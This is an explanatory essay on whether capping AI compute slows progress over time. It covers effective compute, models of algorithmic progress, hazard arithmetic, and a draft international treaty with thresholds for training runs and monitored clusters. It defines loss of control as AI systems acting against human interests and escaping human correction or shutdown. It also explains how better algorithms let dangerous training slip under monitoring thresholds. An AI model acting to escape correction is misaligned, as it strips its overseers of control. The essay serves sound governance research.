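# Compute, algorithms and AI risk: what restricting compute does over time

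## Compute, algorithms and risk over time: the basic terms

Compute, short for computing power, is the arithmetic that computer chips perform when developers build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These systems have improved both because developers have used more compute every year and because researchers have found algorithms and data that get more out of each unit of it. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and some researchers want governments to go much further and cap the compute available to AI developers everywhere, to lower the chance of a catastrophe. The effects of such a cap are fairly easy to work out for the first year but harder for later years, because algorithms keep improving and developers adapt to the cap.

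### What developers spend compute on

A modern AI model is a neural network, essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training means running examples through the network and adjusting those numbers after each mistake. Researchers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage of training that lasts weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and says the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

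Training compute is used to train a model. Developers also need experiment compute to test research ideas before committing to a large training run, and inference compute to run the finished model for users.

The quoted cost of an AI model is usually the cost of its final training run, the one that produces the released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs took 9.6 percent of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The rest of the spending at all three companies went on experiments, generating artificial training data and models that were never released. These percentages measure money, and because experiments leave chips idle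 more often than final runs do, final runs' share of the computation performed is probably somewhat higher.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. The estimate is rough because it relies on press reports of documents shown to investors. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports a similar split at Anthropic in the first half of 2026, when serving customers made up no more than 27 percent of the compute bill and training, research and the company's own use of its models made up at least 66 percent.

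The uses of compute overlap. A developer that has its own model write research code is running inference as part of its research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) emphasizes this overlap because a model that fully automated software engineering would speed up the research that produces its successors. All the uses also draw on the same chips, so a developer can move compute between them as needed.

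### Algorithmic progress

Until about 2017, the best language models were recurrent networks, mostly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). A recurrent network processes text one word at a time and carries forward a running summary, which tends to lose information from much earlier in the text. Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017. It uses a mechanism called attention to compare the words in a passage directly with one another, and it can process them in parallel during training. Nearly all leading models now use it.

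*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares LSTMs and Transformers experimentally. According to Epoch AI's account of the results, a modern Transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, a tiny run by current standards, matched an LSTM trained with 6.3 times as much compute. The Transformer's advantage grew in larger runs, a complication that matters a great deal for compute limits.

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given capability. At a rate of 3x a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take a third of that next year and about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in five years. A developer can use this progress to train an equally capable model with less compute or a better model with the same compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3, a model from five years earlier, but does substantially better on MMLU, a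 broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

The name is a little misleading because it also covers better data. Distillation, for example, trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, used 3 percent of the larger model's training compute and kept 97 percent of its capabilities. But the larger model has to exist first, so distillation helps followers catch up and does not by itself extend what the best models can do.

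### Effective compute

Since more compute and better algorithms can substitute for each other, researchers often combine them in one quantity, effective compute:

E = A × C

C is training compute, and A is the efficiency of algorithms and data relative to a base year. If A is 3, a training run achieves what a run with three times as much compute would have achieved in the base year.

The current growth rate of C is well documented. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models (the most capable ones at any time) has grown 5x a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Most of that growth comes from higher spending. Training costs have risen 3.5x a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023, and the two multiply to slightly more than 5. The pace may not hold even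 without a limit on compute, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5x a year. Training runs can outgrow the chip supply only for a while, by lasting longer or using a larger share of the chips.

For A, take 3x a year as a working figure, though published estimates disagree widely. Effective compute then grows by 5 × 3 = 15x a year. To say how much of this growth compute supplies, simple subtraction will not do. Going from 1 to 15 is a gain of 14 units. More compute alone would have brought 4 of them and better algorithms alone 2, and the remaining 8 exist only because both happened together. Logarithms get round the difficulty by turning the product into a sum:

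log 15 = log 5 + log 3, or in base ten, 1.18 = 0.70 + 0.48

Effective compute grows by 1.18 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, and compute supplies 0.70 of that, or 59 percent. If efficiency improves 10x a year instead of about 3x, effective compute grows 50x a year and compute's share drops to 41 percent.

Published estimates of how much compute and algorithms each contribute to AI progress are similar. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) finds that effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold from 2014, with slightly under two-thirds of the growth coming from physical compute. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) multiplies annual gains of 1.5x from better hardware, 2.5x from investment and 3x from algorithms, and rounds the result down to 10x a year. Using the unrounded figures, algorithms account for 45 percent of the growth. *Scaling Laws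 for Economic Productivity* (2025) measures the time professionals saved on consulting, data analysis and management tasks when they used AI models, and attributes 56 percent of the saving to compute.

Researchers do not observe A directly in any of these studies. They measure capability and compute, and attribute whatever compute does not explain to algorithms. Economists estimate productivity in much the same way, as the growth that labour and capital do not explain. Both methods have the same weakness, because the residual also includes the effects of anything left out of the model.

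If C stops growing and algorithmic progress is unaffected, effective compute grows 3x a year instead of 15x, so a gain that used to take one year takes about two and a half. If efficiency improves 10x a year, growth falls from 50x to 10x, and a gain that used to take one year takes about 1.7. On this arithmetic, a freeze on compute slows progress but doesn't stop it, and the delay is shorter the faster algorithms improve.

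That assumes a freeze would leave algorithmic progress unaffected, and nearly every dispute about compute limits depends on whether this is right. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to make use of them. If compute were frozen in that case, capability would eventually stop rising, however much the algorithms improved. The paper also raises the possibility that researchers facing a long shortage would develop methods better suited to small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. So 3x a year could be too high as a forecast of progress under a freeze, though the possibility that it is too low can't be ruled out.

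### Kinds of compute limit

A compute limit is any rule that caps, or slows the growth of, the compute available for AI development. Such rules vary considerably and affect different parts of the arithmetic above.

A government could set a ceiling on single training runs, forbidding any run above a certain number of FLOP. Regulators have mostly used such thresholds, for instance 10²⁶ FLOP, to decide which developers must report to them or take precautions, rather than to prohibit runs. A run ceiling does not restrict experiments or inference. If final runs account for about a tenth of a leading developer's research spending, most research, including the search for better algorithms, could continue as before.

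A ceiling on the total stock of chips constrains all three uses, since a developer that wants more compute for one must take it from another. But it does not immediately freeze training compute, because a developer can shift chips to training from the other uses. By the 2024 estimates, OpenAI spent roughly $0.5 billion of its $6.8 billion of compute on final runs. In principle, it could have increased the compute for those runs about fourteenfold without adding a chip, by stopping every experiment and turning away every customer. No company would go that far, but a smaller shift would still increase training compute.

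Milder rules would slow the growth of compute without stopping it. If training compute doubled each year instead of growing 5x, and efficiency still improved 3x, effective compute would grow 6x a year. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues raise the related idea of a large public reserve of compute, which governments could use to adjust the amount of compute in the economy and therefore the pace of AI progress.

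A restriction can also deny compute to one country, as the American export controls on chips for China aim to do. This lowers C for that country's developers but not for others, so the frontier need not slow. It does change the gap between the leaders and the restricted country, whose researchers can still read what others publish.

All these rules act on chips because chips are easier to control than ideas. Training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of them in power-hungry data centres, which are hard to hide, and a government can block the sale of chips far more easily than the spread of an algorithm. The supply chain is also highly concentrated, with a few companies, at some steps only one, dominating chip design, chip fabrication and the making of fabrication equipment. Heim and colleagues, who make this case in detail, also warn that intrusive control of compute could infringe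 civil liberties and entrench authoritarian governments. Those risks count against a limit, whatever its effect on safety.

### Hazard and cumulative risk

The argument for limits is mostly about two kinds of catastrophe. One is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer correct them or shut them down. The other is mass-casualty misuse, in which people use AI to kill on a very large scale, for example with a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025, after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build such weapons.

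Compute limits probably address the risk of losing control of AI better than the risk of misuse, since the systems people fear losing control of are generally the largest. But some dangerous tools may be small. AlphaFold 2, a specialised model that predicts the shapes of proteins with superhuman accuracy, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. A limit low enough to cover models of that size would also cover many harmless ones.

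To compare policies over several years one needs a way of adding up danger. The hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Add up the hazards of all the months in a period and call the sum H. The probability of a catastrophe at some point in the period is then

P = 1 − exp(−H)

The formula uses an exponential because a catastrophe can happen in the tenth month only if the first nine passed without one. Each month removes a small fraction of the remaining chance of safety, so the monthly chances of avoiding catastrophe are multiplied together. Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard is 1 percent a month. Over a year, H is 0.12 and P is about 11 percent, slightly below the 12 percent that adding the monthly hazards gives. Over five years, H is 0.6 and P is 45 percent, far below the 60 percent that addition gives.

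An estimate of how a compute limit changes risk therefore has to include the years after the limit ends. Suppose a limit halves the hazard from 1 percent a month to 0.5 percent for a year and then lapses, and developers make up lost ground so quickly that the hazard is 1.5 percent a month for the following year. Over the first year, the limit cuts the risk from 11 percent to 6 percent. Over both years, H is 0.06 + 0.18 = 0.24, the same as it would have been at 1 percent a month with no limit, so the risk is 21 percent either way. The limit would have lowered the two-year risk if the rebound had been smaller and raised it if the rebound had been larger. Which outcome is realistic depends partly on whether the danger comes from each month spent with powerful systems or from each advance to a more powerful one, and partly on what people do with the extra time.

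### Four views

There are roughly four views on what a compute limit does over time. The first is that it slows algorithmic progress as well as training runs, because researchers need compute to find and test improvements and because, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests, much of the measured improvement has come from changes that help more as training runs grow. The second is that better algorithms will erode the limit. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how the compute needed for a dangerous model could fall until small, unmonitored clusters are enough. The third is that restriction now will make later progress faster and riskier, because unused capacity accumulates in the meantime. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives this view some support, because in it a lab that pauses while its stock of chips keeps growing reaches each later level of capability with more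 compute than it would otherwise have had. The fourth is that governments that want to slow AI should hold back software, meaning research on algorithms and its spread, and let hardware grow.

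## The view that restricting compute slows algorithmic progress too

With training compute frozen, effective compute would grow 3x a year only if researchers kept finding better algorithms at the old pace. Some forecasters doubt they could, because researchers find algorithms largely by running experiments on the same chips used for training. If these forecasters are right, a limit on compute would gain a good deal more time than the 3x figure suggests.

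### Why finding algorithms takes compute

Suppose a researcher has an idea for adjusting a network's numbers more efficiently during training. The researcher can rarely tell from theory whether it will work, so they train one small model with the change and one without it, compare them, and repeat the comparison at larger sizes, since an advantage in small models can vanish in big ones. A developer would wait for these results before risking the change in a run that costs many millions of dollars. Most ideas fail along the way, and testing those uses chips too. This is partly why final training runs account for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute, by Denain and Wu's figures.

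Algorithmic progress also takes more compute as it goes on. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* presents this as the sceptic's case against very fast progress: researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each later one takes more experiments. On this argument, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can learn to run its experiments more efficiently, but those gains run out and its algorithmic progress slows.

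A comment under the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most of the clever algorithms of recent decades would not exist if the price of computation had never fallen. Researchers could not have afforded the trial and error that published papers leave out, and anyone who found something anyway would have tested it on models too small to convince colleagues. This is hard to prove because it concerns a history that didn't happen, but it identifies a real gap in the usual accounting. A calculation that credits 59 percent of progress to compute and 41 percent to algorithms describes how fast each input grew, but doesn't show how much of the 41 percent would have happened if compute had stood still. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* presents evidence that many improvements help mainly in large runs, which gives some reason to think that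 a good part of it would not have.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that algorithmic research relies on the same narrow chip supply chain as training and inference, which gives a limit on chips more leverage.

### From compute growth to longer tasks

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) turn the argument into a small mathematical model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure capability by time horizon, a statistic from METR, which tests what AI systems can do. An AI system's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the system completes half the time. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon of the best systems doubled about every seven months.

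Call the time horizon Y. The model assumes that it depends on effective compute and on nothing else:

Y = F(A × C)

As before, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of algorithms. F can be almost any smooth function. Now write g for a growth rate, so that g_Y is the yearly growth rate of the time horizon on a logarithmic scale. Differentiating gives

g_Y = ε × (g_A + g_C)

where ε is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1 percent.

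So far nothing connects algorithms to chips. The connection comes from a standard economic model of how researchers produce ideas, due to the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × X^λ

X is experiment compute, k is a constant, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A makes the equation easier to read:

g_A = k × X^λ / A^β

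More experiments raise the growth rate of efficiency. Past success lowers it, because A is in the denominator. If experiment compute grows very fast, the top of the fraction outruns the bottom and algorithmic progress speeds up, but then A also rises faster and the bottom catches up. The growth rate settles where top and bottom grow equally fast, which means

g_A = (λ/β) × g_X

In the long run, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the growth rate of experiment compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that if compute keeps growing at its recent pace, half of any gap between the actual rate of algorithmic progress and this long-run rate closes within months.

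Under a complete freeze, X stays constant and every improvement in A makes the next one slower. Suppose efficiency is improving 3x a year when the freeze begins. If β = 1, a value chosen only to simplify the arithmetic, efficiency rises about 6.5-fold in five years, compared with 243-fold at a steady 3x a year. If β = 0.5, it rises about 14-fold. In both cases, effective compute grows no more in five years under the freeze than it did in about one year before it, when training compute was also growing 5x a year.

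For the last step, Whitfill and colleagues assume that developers divide their research compute between experiments and training in fixed proportions. Both then grow at the rate of the total, R, and

g_Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g_R

If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon also halves. This result assumes that ε stays the same as models improve. The evidence offered for this assumption is that research compute and time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which would have been very unlikely if ε had been changing.

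For OpenAI, the company with the most data, research compute and task length have grown at nearly the same rate, so ten times the research compute has gone with tasks nearly ten times as long. Training compute explains only part of that. With ε estimated at about 0.454, ten times the training compute with unchanged algorithms would make tasks 2.8 times as long. The model assumes that the rest comes from better algorithms, and that those come from the experiments that found them. But OpenAI's staff also grew exponentially over the period, and a model based on staff numbers could have fitted the same trend.

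### How far the data support the model

Whitfill and colleagues check one piece of the model against real systems. If ε is constant, then within a family of models that use the same algorithms and differ only in training compute, the logarithm of time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, and the slope should be the same for every family. They tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each released in several sizes. For most of the 30 data points, they inferred the time horizon from scores on other benchmarks. They also ran Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does.

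A single slope fitted both model families well. Once each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level, the slope explained 90.6 percent of the remaining variation (an R-squared of 0.906). The largest models did somewhat worse than the line predicted. One possible cause is that Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same body of text, which gave the biggest model too little data for its size. Adjusting for this by replacing each model's actual training compute with the smallest amount that could have produced an equally well-trained model raised the R-squared to 0.949.

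This is decent evidence that capability rises smoothly with training compute over about four orders of magnitude. It does not show whether researchers need compute to find algorithms, because the algorithms do not change within the chosen families. The part of the model that matters most for compute limits still depends on Jones's equation and on how plausible the story behind it is. Whitfill and colleagues describe the evidence as limited, with only two families and some sign of flattening at the top. They also use the fitted slope to estimate the pace of algorithmic progress at 3.5x a year, which is close to the usual figure but has a 95 percent interval from about 2x to 37x.

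The model can be criticised for leaving out researchers, who would still produce ideas if chips were limited. An appendix adds them to the equation, giving labour about two-thirds of the weight in research and compute one-third. Halving the growth of compute then lowers the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent, compared with 50 percent in the simple version.

Adding human researchers changes the answer surprisingly little, for two reasons. OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6x a year, much more slowly than its compute, so labour was contributing only modest growth. Slower compute growth also directly slows the growth of training runs, whatever happens in research. The difference is larger for algorithms alone. If compute had been growing 5x a year, the same figures imply that halving its growth would slow algorithmic progress by about 31 percent, rather than by half. The claim that restricting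 compute slows algorithmic progress therefore still holds when human researchers are included, but the effect is smaller than the headline result suggests.

### A forecast from OpenAI's own spending plans

Predicting a date with the model requires assumptions about how compute will grow. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which *The Information* reported in 2025, and assumed that growth then continues at the final year's rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at close to its historical pace until about 2028 and then slows.

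AI that completes month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years relative to a simple extension of the trend. Higher milestones slip further because more of the progress they require comes after the slowdown begins. If growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 would slip by one year, and one due at the start of 2032 would slip by four.

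The delays are longer if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real. Refitting the curve so that each extra unit of effective compute helps a little less than the one before increases the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven. All these dates come from data up to 2025 and are less reliable now. The gaps between the two paths are more informative than the years themselves.

The forecast also rules out by assumption the outcome that people who favour limits fear most, a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. It treats experiment compute as the only input to research, so a million AI researchers would discover no more than a few hundred people using the same chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and regard their forecast as valid only until such an explosion begins, if one does. Economists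 do not know how well research labour can substitute for compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds easy substitution in one version of its model and poor substitution in another.

### What a tenfold cut would do

A compute limit might still slow progress once AI systems do much of the research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a list of open research questions called *Plan A* in 2026. Its best guess is that an intelligence explosion would go about 6x slower with a tenth of the research compute, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5x to 8x. The title of an update the group published in November 2026 puts the intelligence explosion in 2027.

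The estimate compares two versions of a company that has just reached some milestone in AI capability. In one, its compute and staff stay frozen, while in the other, its compute falls to a tenth and then stays frozen. The factor of 6 is the ratio of the times the two versions need to reach a later milestone, so it comes on top of any slowdown from the freeze itself. The cut applies in equal proportion to experiments, final training runs and the compute that runs automated researchers. Automation therefore does not simply make up for the cut, because the AI researchers run on the same chips.

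The usual formula for effective compute, E = A × C, handles a sudden cut badly if C is all the training compute a company has ever used. Dividing C by ten to represent a tenfold cut exaggerates the slowdown, because it makes the company's capability drop at once, as if the cut had erased the models it already has. Leaving C alone understates the slowdown. The company keeps nearly all its effective compute, and every new algorithm multiplies it, as if a discovery made this year improved training runs that ended three years ago. In fact, a company has to use new compute to get any benefit from a new algorithm, and after the cut it has a tenth as much to use.

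The model behind the estimate avoids this by applying efficiency only to the training that happens from now on:

dE/dt = A × T

T is the training compute the company uses per year. E is now a running total in which past training keeps the value it had at the time. The pace of progress is the growth rate of E, which equals A × T / E. Efficiency follows the same kind of law as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, with research effort divided by A^β, which represents the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

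Let r be the factor by which the cut directly reduces research effort, and let N be the overall slowdown, measured when both versions of the company have the same capability. The company with fewer chips improves its algorithms r times more slowly from the start. It also needs better algorithms than the other version to reach the same capability, and better algorithms are harder to improve further. So

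N = r × (A_cut / A_full)^β

How much better do its algorithms have to be? It trains on a tenth of the hardware but spends N times as long getting there, so it needs algorithms 10/N times as good. Substituting 10/N for the ratio and solving gives

N = (r × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

The formula gives sensible results at the extremes. If β is very large, further improvement in algorithms is practically impossible, so the company has to make up for the missing hardware entirely with time, and N approaches 10. If β is close to zero, good algorithms are no harder to improve than bad ones, and N approaches r.

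In a middle case, where r = 4 and β = 1, N is the square root of 40, or about 6.3. The company with fewer chips takes 6.3 times as long to reach each capability and has algorithms about 1.6 times as good when it gets there. The result varies moderately with the inputs. Taking r = 2 and β = 0.5 gives 3.4, while r = 6 and β = 2 gives 8.4, which roughly span the project's interval.

The slowdown is greatest at first, then partly eases. On the day of the cut, the company's algorithms and accumulated effective compute are unchanged, but its training computation falls tenfold, so its pace of progress does too. Algorithms then keep improving, which makes each remaining unit of training worth more, while the accumulated total grows slowly. The pace rises until it matches the rate at which algorithms improve. That rate is lower than before the cut because the company runs fewer experiments, so the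 recovery is incomplete. In the middle case, the company at first progresses at a tenth of the pace of an uncut company with equal capability, and eventually at a little under a sixth. Someone who judged the policy by its first few months would therefore overestimate its effect somewhat.

The project polled AI researchers to estimate how much research effort depends on experiment compute, and it attributes most of its uncertainty to not knowing how fast software is improving today. The 80 percent interval therefore reflects informed guesses fed through a model. One simplification probably makes the estimate too low. The model treats all training as a single continuous run, but developers sometimes have to start a new model from scratch, which is much harder with a tenth of the chips. A cut made earlier, while people still do most of the research, would have a smaller effect. For a cut made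 two years before AI could fully automate coding, the median slowdown is about 5x.

Stopping the growth of compute takes longer to have an effect than cutting compute, and the size of the effect depends heavily on when growth stops. In one run of the project's forecasting model, AI fully automates coding in 2030 without intervention. Stopping the growth of training and experiment compute at the start of 2027 delays that to 2039, but stopping it at the start of 2029 delays it only to March 2031, because developers would by then have most of the chips they needed. Even the later stop lengthens the time between automated coding and superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best people at nearly everything) from about 1.3 years to 4.

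### Restricting chips and letting algorithms continue slowly

If compute limits slow algorithms this much, governments might not need to regulate research at all. AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* takes nearly the opposite approach. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 mainly by holding back algorithms, while the stock of chips keeps growing. In discussing the scenario, one of its contributors, from the organisation Lightcone, proposed a variant in which governments would keep many of the other measures but rely mainly on heavy restrictions on the chip supply. Algorithmic progress would continue, but far more slowly for lack of compute. The contributor guessed that in many cases these restrictions alone would gain 15 to 30 years.

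The guess came without a calculation, but a rough one is possible. Suppose half of all progress comes directly from growing compute, the other half comes from better algorithms, and half of that algorithmic progress also depends on growing compute. Stopping compute growth would then cut progress to a quarter of its former pace. Five years' worth of progress would take 20 years, a delay of 15, and ten years' worth would take 40, a delay of 30. So the guess is coherent if superintelligence is at least five years away at today's pace when the restriction begins. If it is only two years away, the slowdown would delay it by six years, and governments would have to reduce the existing stock of chips to delay it further.

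The AI Futures Project has said it would like someone to work out such a scenario in detail, and considers it more enforceable than its own plan. Counting chips is much more clear-cut than deciding whether a laboratory's new training method is forbidden progress. But the scenario works only if algorithms improve slowly without more compute for decades, even though researchers would have strong reasons to look for methods that need less of it. A model fitted to years of rapidly growing compute is weak evidence that progress would stay that slow.

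### Compute growth may slow without any limit

Compute has grown quickly partly because developers could get more of it quickly. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that this was about to change because larger projects have longer lead times, the delay between planning a project and deploying the resulting model. A developer could once rent all the chips it needed within days. Buying a billion dollars' worth takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Epoch thinks a new factory would become necessary when a single laboratory invests around $300 billion.

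Investors are unlikely to commit such sums all at once because the returns are uncertain. They will pay for one expansion, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next. Longer lead times lengthen each round. Epoch's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had roughly $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2x a year. If that growth continued, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but Epoch expected the longer lead times to delay it until around 2035.

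Like Whitfill and colleagues, Epoch argues that slower growth in compute means fewer or smaller experiments, and so fewer algorithmic discoveries. It also gives reasons to doubt that compute growth will slow. Investors may learn to judge returns without waiting for deployment, and xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Even if compute growth does slow, training runs could keep growing at their old pace for another year or two by taking a larger share of the chips.

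The effect of a compute limit should be measured against the growth expected without it, rather than against the old trend. If training compute would otherwise grow 5x a year, a freeze removes 0.70 orders of magnitude of growth a year. If it would grow only 2x, the same freeze removes 0.30, and much of the apparent delay from the policy would have happened anyway. By the middle of 2026 there was little sign of a slowdown in the world's total compute. An Epoch data page among the sources for 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) shows global AI computing capacity doubling every seven months, or about 3.3x a year. This does not yet refute the prediction of a slowdown, since companies decided on much of the capacity now coming into use one to three years ago.

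## The view that better algorithms erode a compute limit

A limit on chips may slow the search for better algorithms, but hardly anyone expects it to stop. As long as algorithms keep improving, developers get more capability from the same number of FLOP each year, so a limit fixed in FLOP protects people less and less. On this view, a government that caps compute gains some time and has to do something else before that time runs out.

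### How a fixed limit wears out

Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, argues in *The Closing Window* that better algorithms erode a compute limit. He considers a policy in which governments forbid training runs above a compute threshold and monitor every large cluster of chips. The policy works only while training a dangerous system requires both more compute than the threshold allows and a cluster big enough for inspectors to find.

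Better algorithms eventually undo both conditions. First, a developer can legally train a dangerous system in a monitored data centre, so the government has to lower the threshold. Some years later, people can train one on a cluster that nobody monitors. Lowering the threshold then achieves little, because inspectors can't tell who is obeying it. If nothing interrupts the process, a single consumer graphics chip could eventually be enough.

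The timing depends on two numbers. Let M be the margin, meaning the compute a dangerous system needs today divided by the limit, and let a be the factor by which that need falls each year. The margin is gone after

t = log M / log a

years. Barnett cites estimates of a from 3 to 60, a range so wide because researchers measure different things. For the limit and the unmonitored cluster, one can borrow figures from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that Barnett wrote with three MIRI colleagues. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them can perform about 10²² operations in a week. Suppose a dangerous system would take 10²⁷ FLOP today, 1,000 times the limit.

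| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until a legal run is enough | Years until 16 H100s could do it in a week |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| 10x | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 60x | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The last column favors the regulator because it assumes the run must finish in a week, and a determined group would accept a longer one. On the day a legal run becomes enough, 16 chips could do the same job in two years. If algorithms improve 3x a year and the group waits another year before starting, the same chips would need eight months.

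Because the formula uses logarithms, a stricter limit gains less time than one might expect. Cutting the threshold tenfold adds 2.1 years if algorithms improve 3x a year, one year at 10x and about seven months at 60x. The margin, M, is also a guess, since Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. If M is actually 10 instead of 1,000, the limit provides only 2.1 years, one year or about seven months of protection at those rates.

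Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another discovery of that size would reduce the 6.3 years in the table to 4.5. Such jumps worry them because, unlike steady erosion, they may come without warning. They also worry that an approach other than today's neural networks might succeed with far less compute, and then the whole calculation would no longer apply. People learn from much less data than AI models do, which suggests that much better algorithms exist.

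Still, the table assumes that algorithms keep improving at their old rate under the limit, and Whitfill and colleagues' model casts doubt on that. If experiment compute is frozen and ideas get harder to find at the milder of the two rates used earlier (β = 0.5), a thousandfold gain in efficiency takes about 56 years instead of 6.3, though I would not plan around either number.

 

The 56-year figure extrapolates a model far beyond its data, and it applies only if a government freezes the stock of chips. A compute cap on individual training runs does not restrict most experiments, so the table is the better guide to the effects of that limit.

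### Lowering the limit every year

A government could try to keep its margin by lowering the threshold as fast as algorithms improve. If they improve 3x a year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and to about 4 × 10²¹ after five. By then the ban would cover training runs that Scher and colleagues now consider too small to need any oversight.

The size of an unmonitored cluster would have to shrink at the same pace. A limit of sixteen H100s would fall to about five after a year and to less than one after about two and a half years. At 10x a year, it would fall below one chip in about 14 months, and at 60x in about eight. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so inspectors would start by looking for installations of that price and soon have to look for single machines costing about $30,000. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can find data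 centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers at all, and think it would be wrong to try.

Lowering the thresholds would also be politically awkward. Under the draft treaty, the head of its technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. Each reduction would outlaw work that had been legal the year before, and would not affect models that developers had already trained.

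### Why the argument leads to limits on research

*The Closing Window* rates each way of losing control over AI development by how easily governments could reverse it. It rates the spread of chips into untracked hands as "difficult" to reverse and continued algorithmic progress as "almost impossible". Barnett gives no separate argument for the second rating, but the reason is probably that a training method is only a few pages of text or code, which thousands of people may have read. Police can't seize that as they could a chip. Methods are smaller and easier to remember than trained models, and he makes a similar point even about those: the largest open ones take up only about a terabyte, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

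A late start is therefore expensive. Restrictions on research can stop the margin from shrinking further, but they can't restore what has already gone.

Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI progress for more than a few months. This is easiest to defend at the fast end of his range. At 60x a year, efficiency rises almost eightfold in six months, compared with 1.7-fold at 3x a year, so capabilities would keep rising quickly even if training compute stayed flat. At the slower rate, a government that only wanted to keep developers below some dangerous level, and had a wide margin, might manage for several years with a training limit alone.

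If AI systems learn to do AI research themselves, rules aimed at human researchers would miss much of the work, which would look like ordinary inference to an inspector. Scher and colleagues wanted a halt before that point, and judged in August 2025 that existing systems had not clearly reached it. That judgement needs rechecking with every new generation of models.

### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that combines a training limit with a ban on some research. The United States and China would lead it, and each could verify compliance independently.

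The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to submit its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign of forbidden research. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission. The treaty would also ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further, because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the main threshold by mid-2025, and many are free to download.

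The main threshold is deliberately low, to leave a buffer below the compute used for leading models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶. But if algorithms become 3x more efficient each year, then in a little over four years a legal run would achieve what 10²⁶ FLOP achieves today, so the drafters did not rely on the threshold alone.

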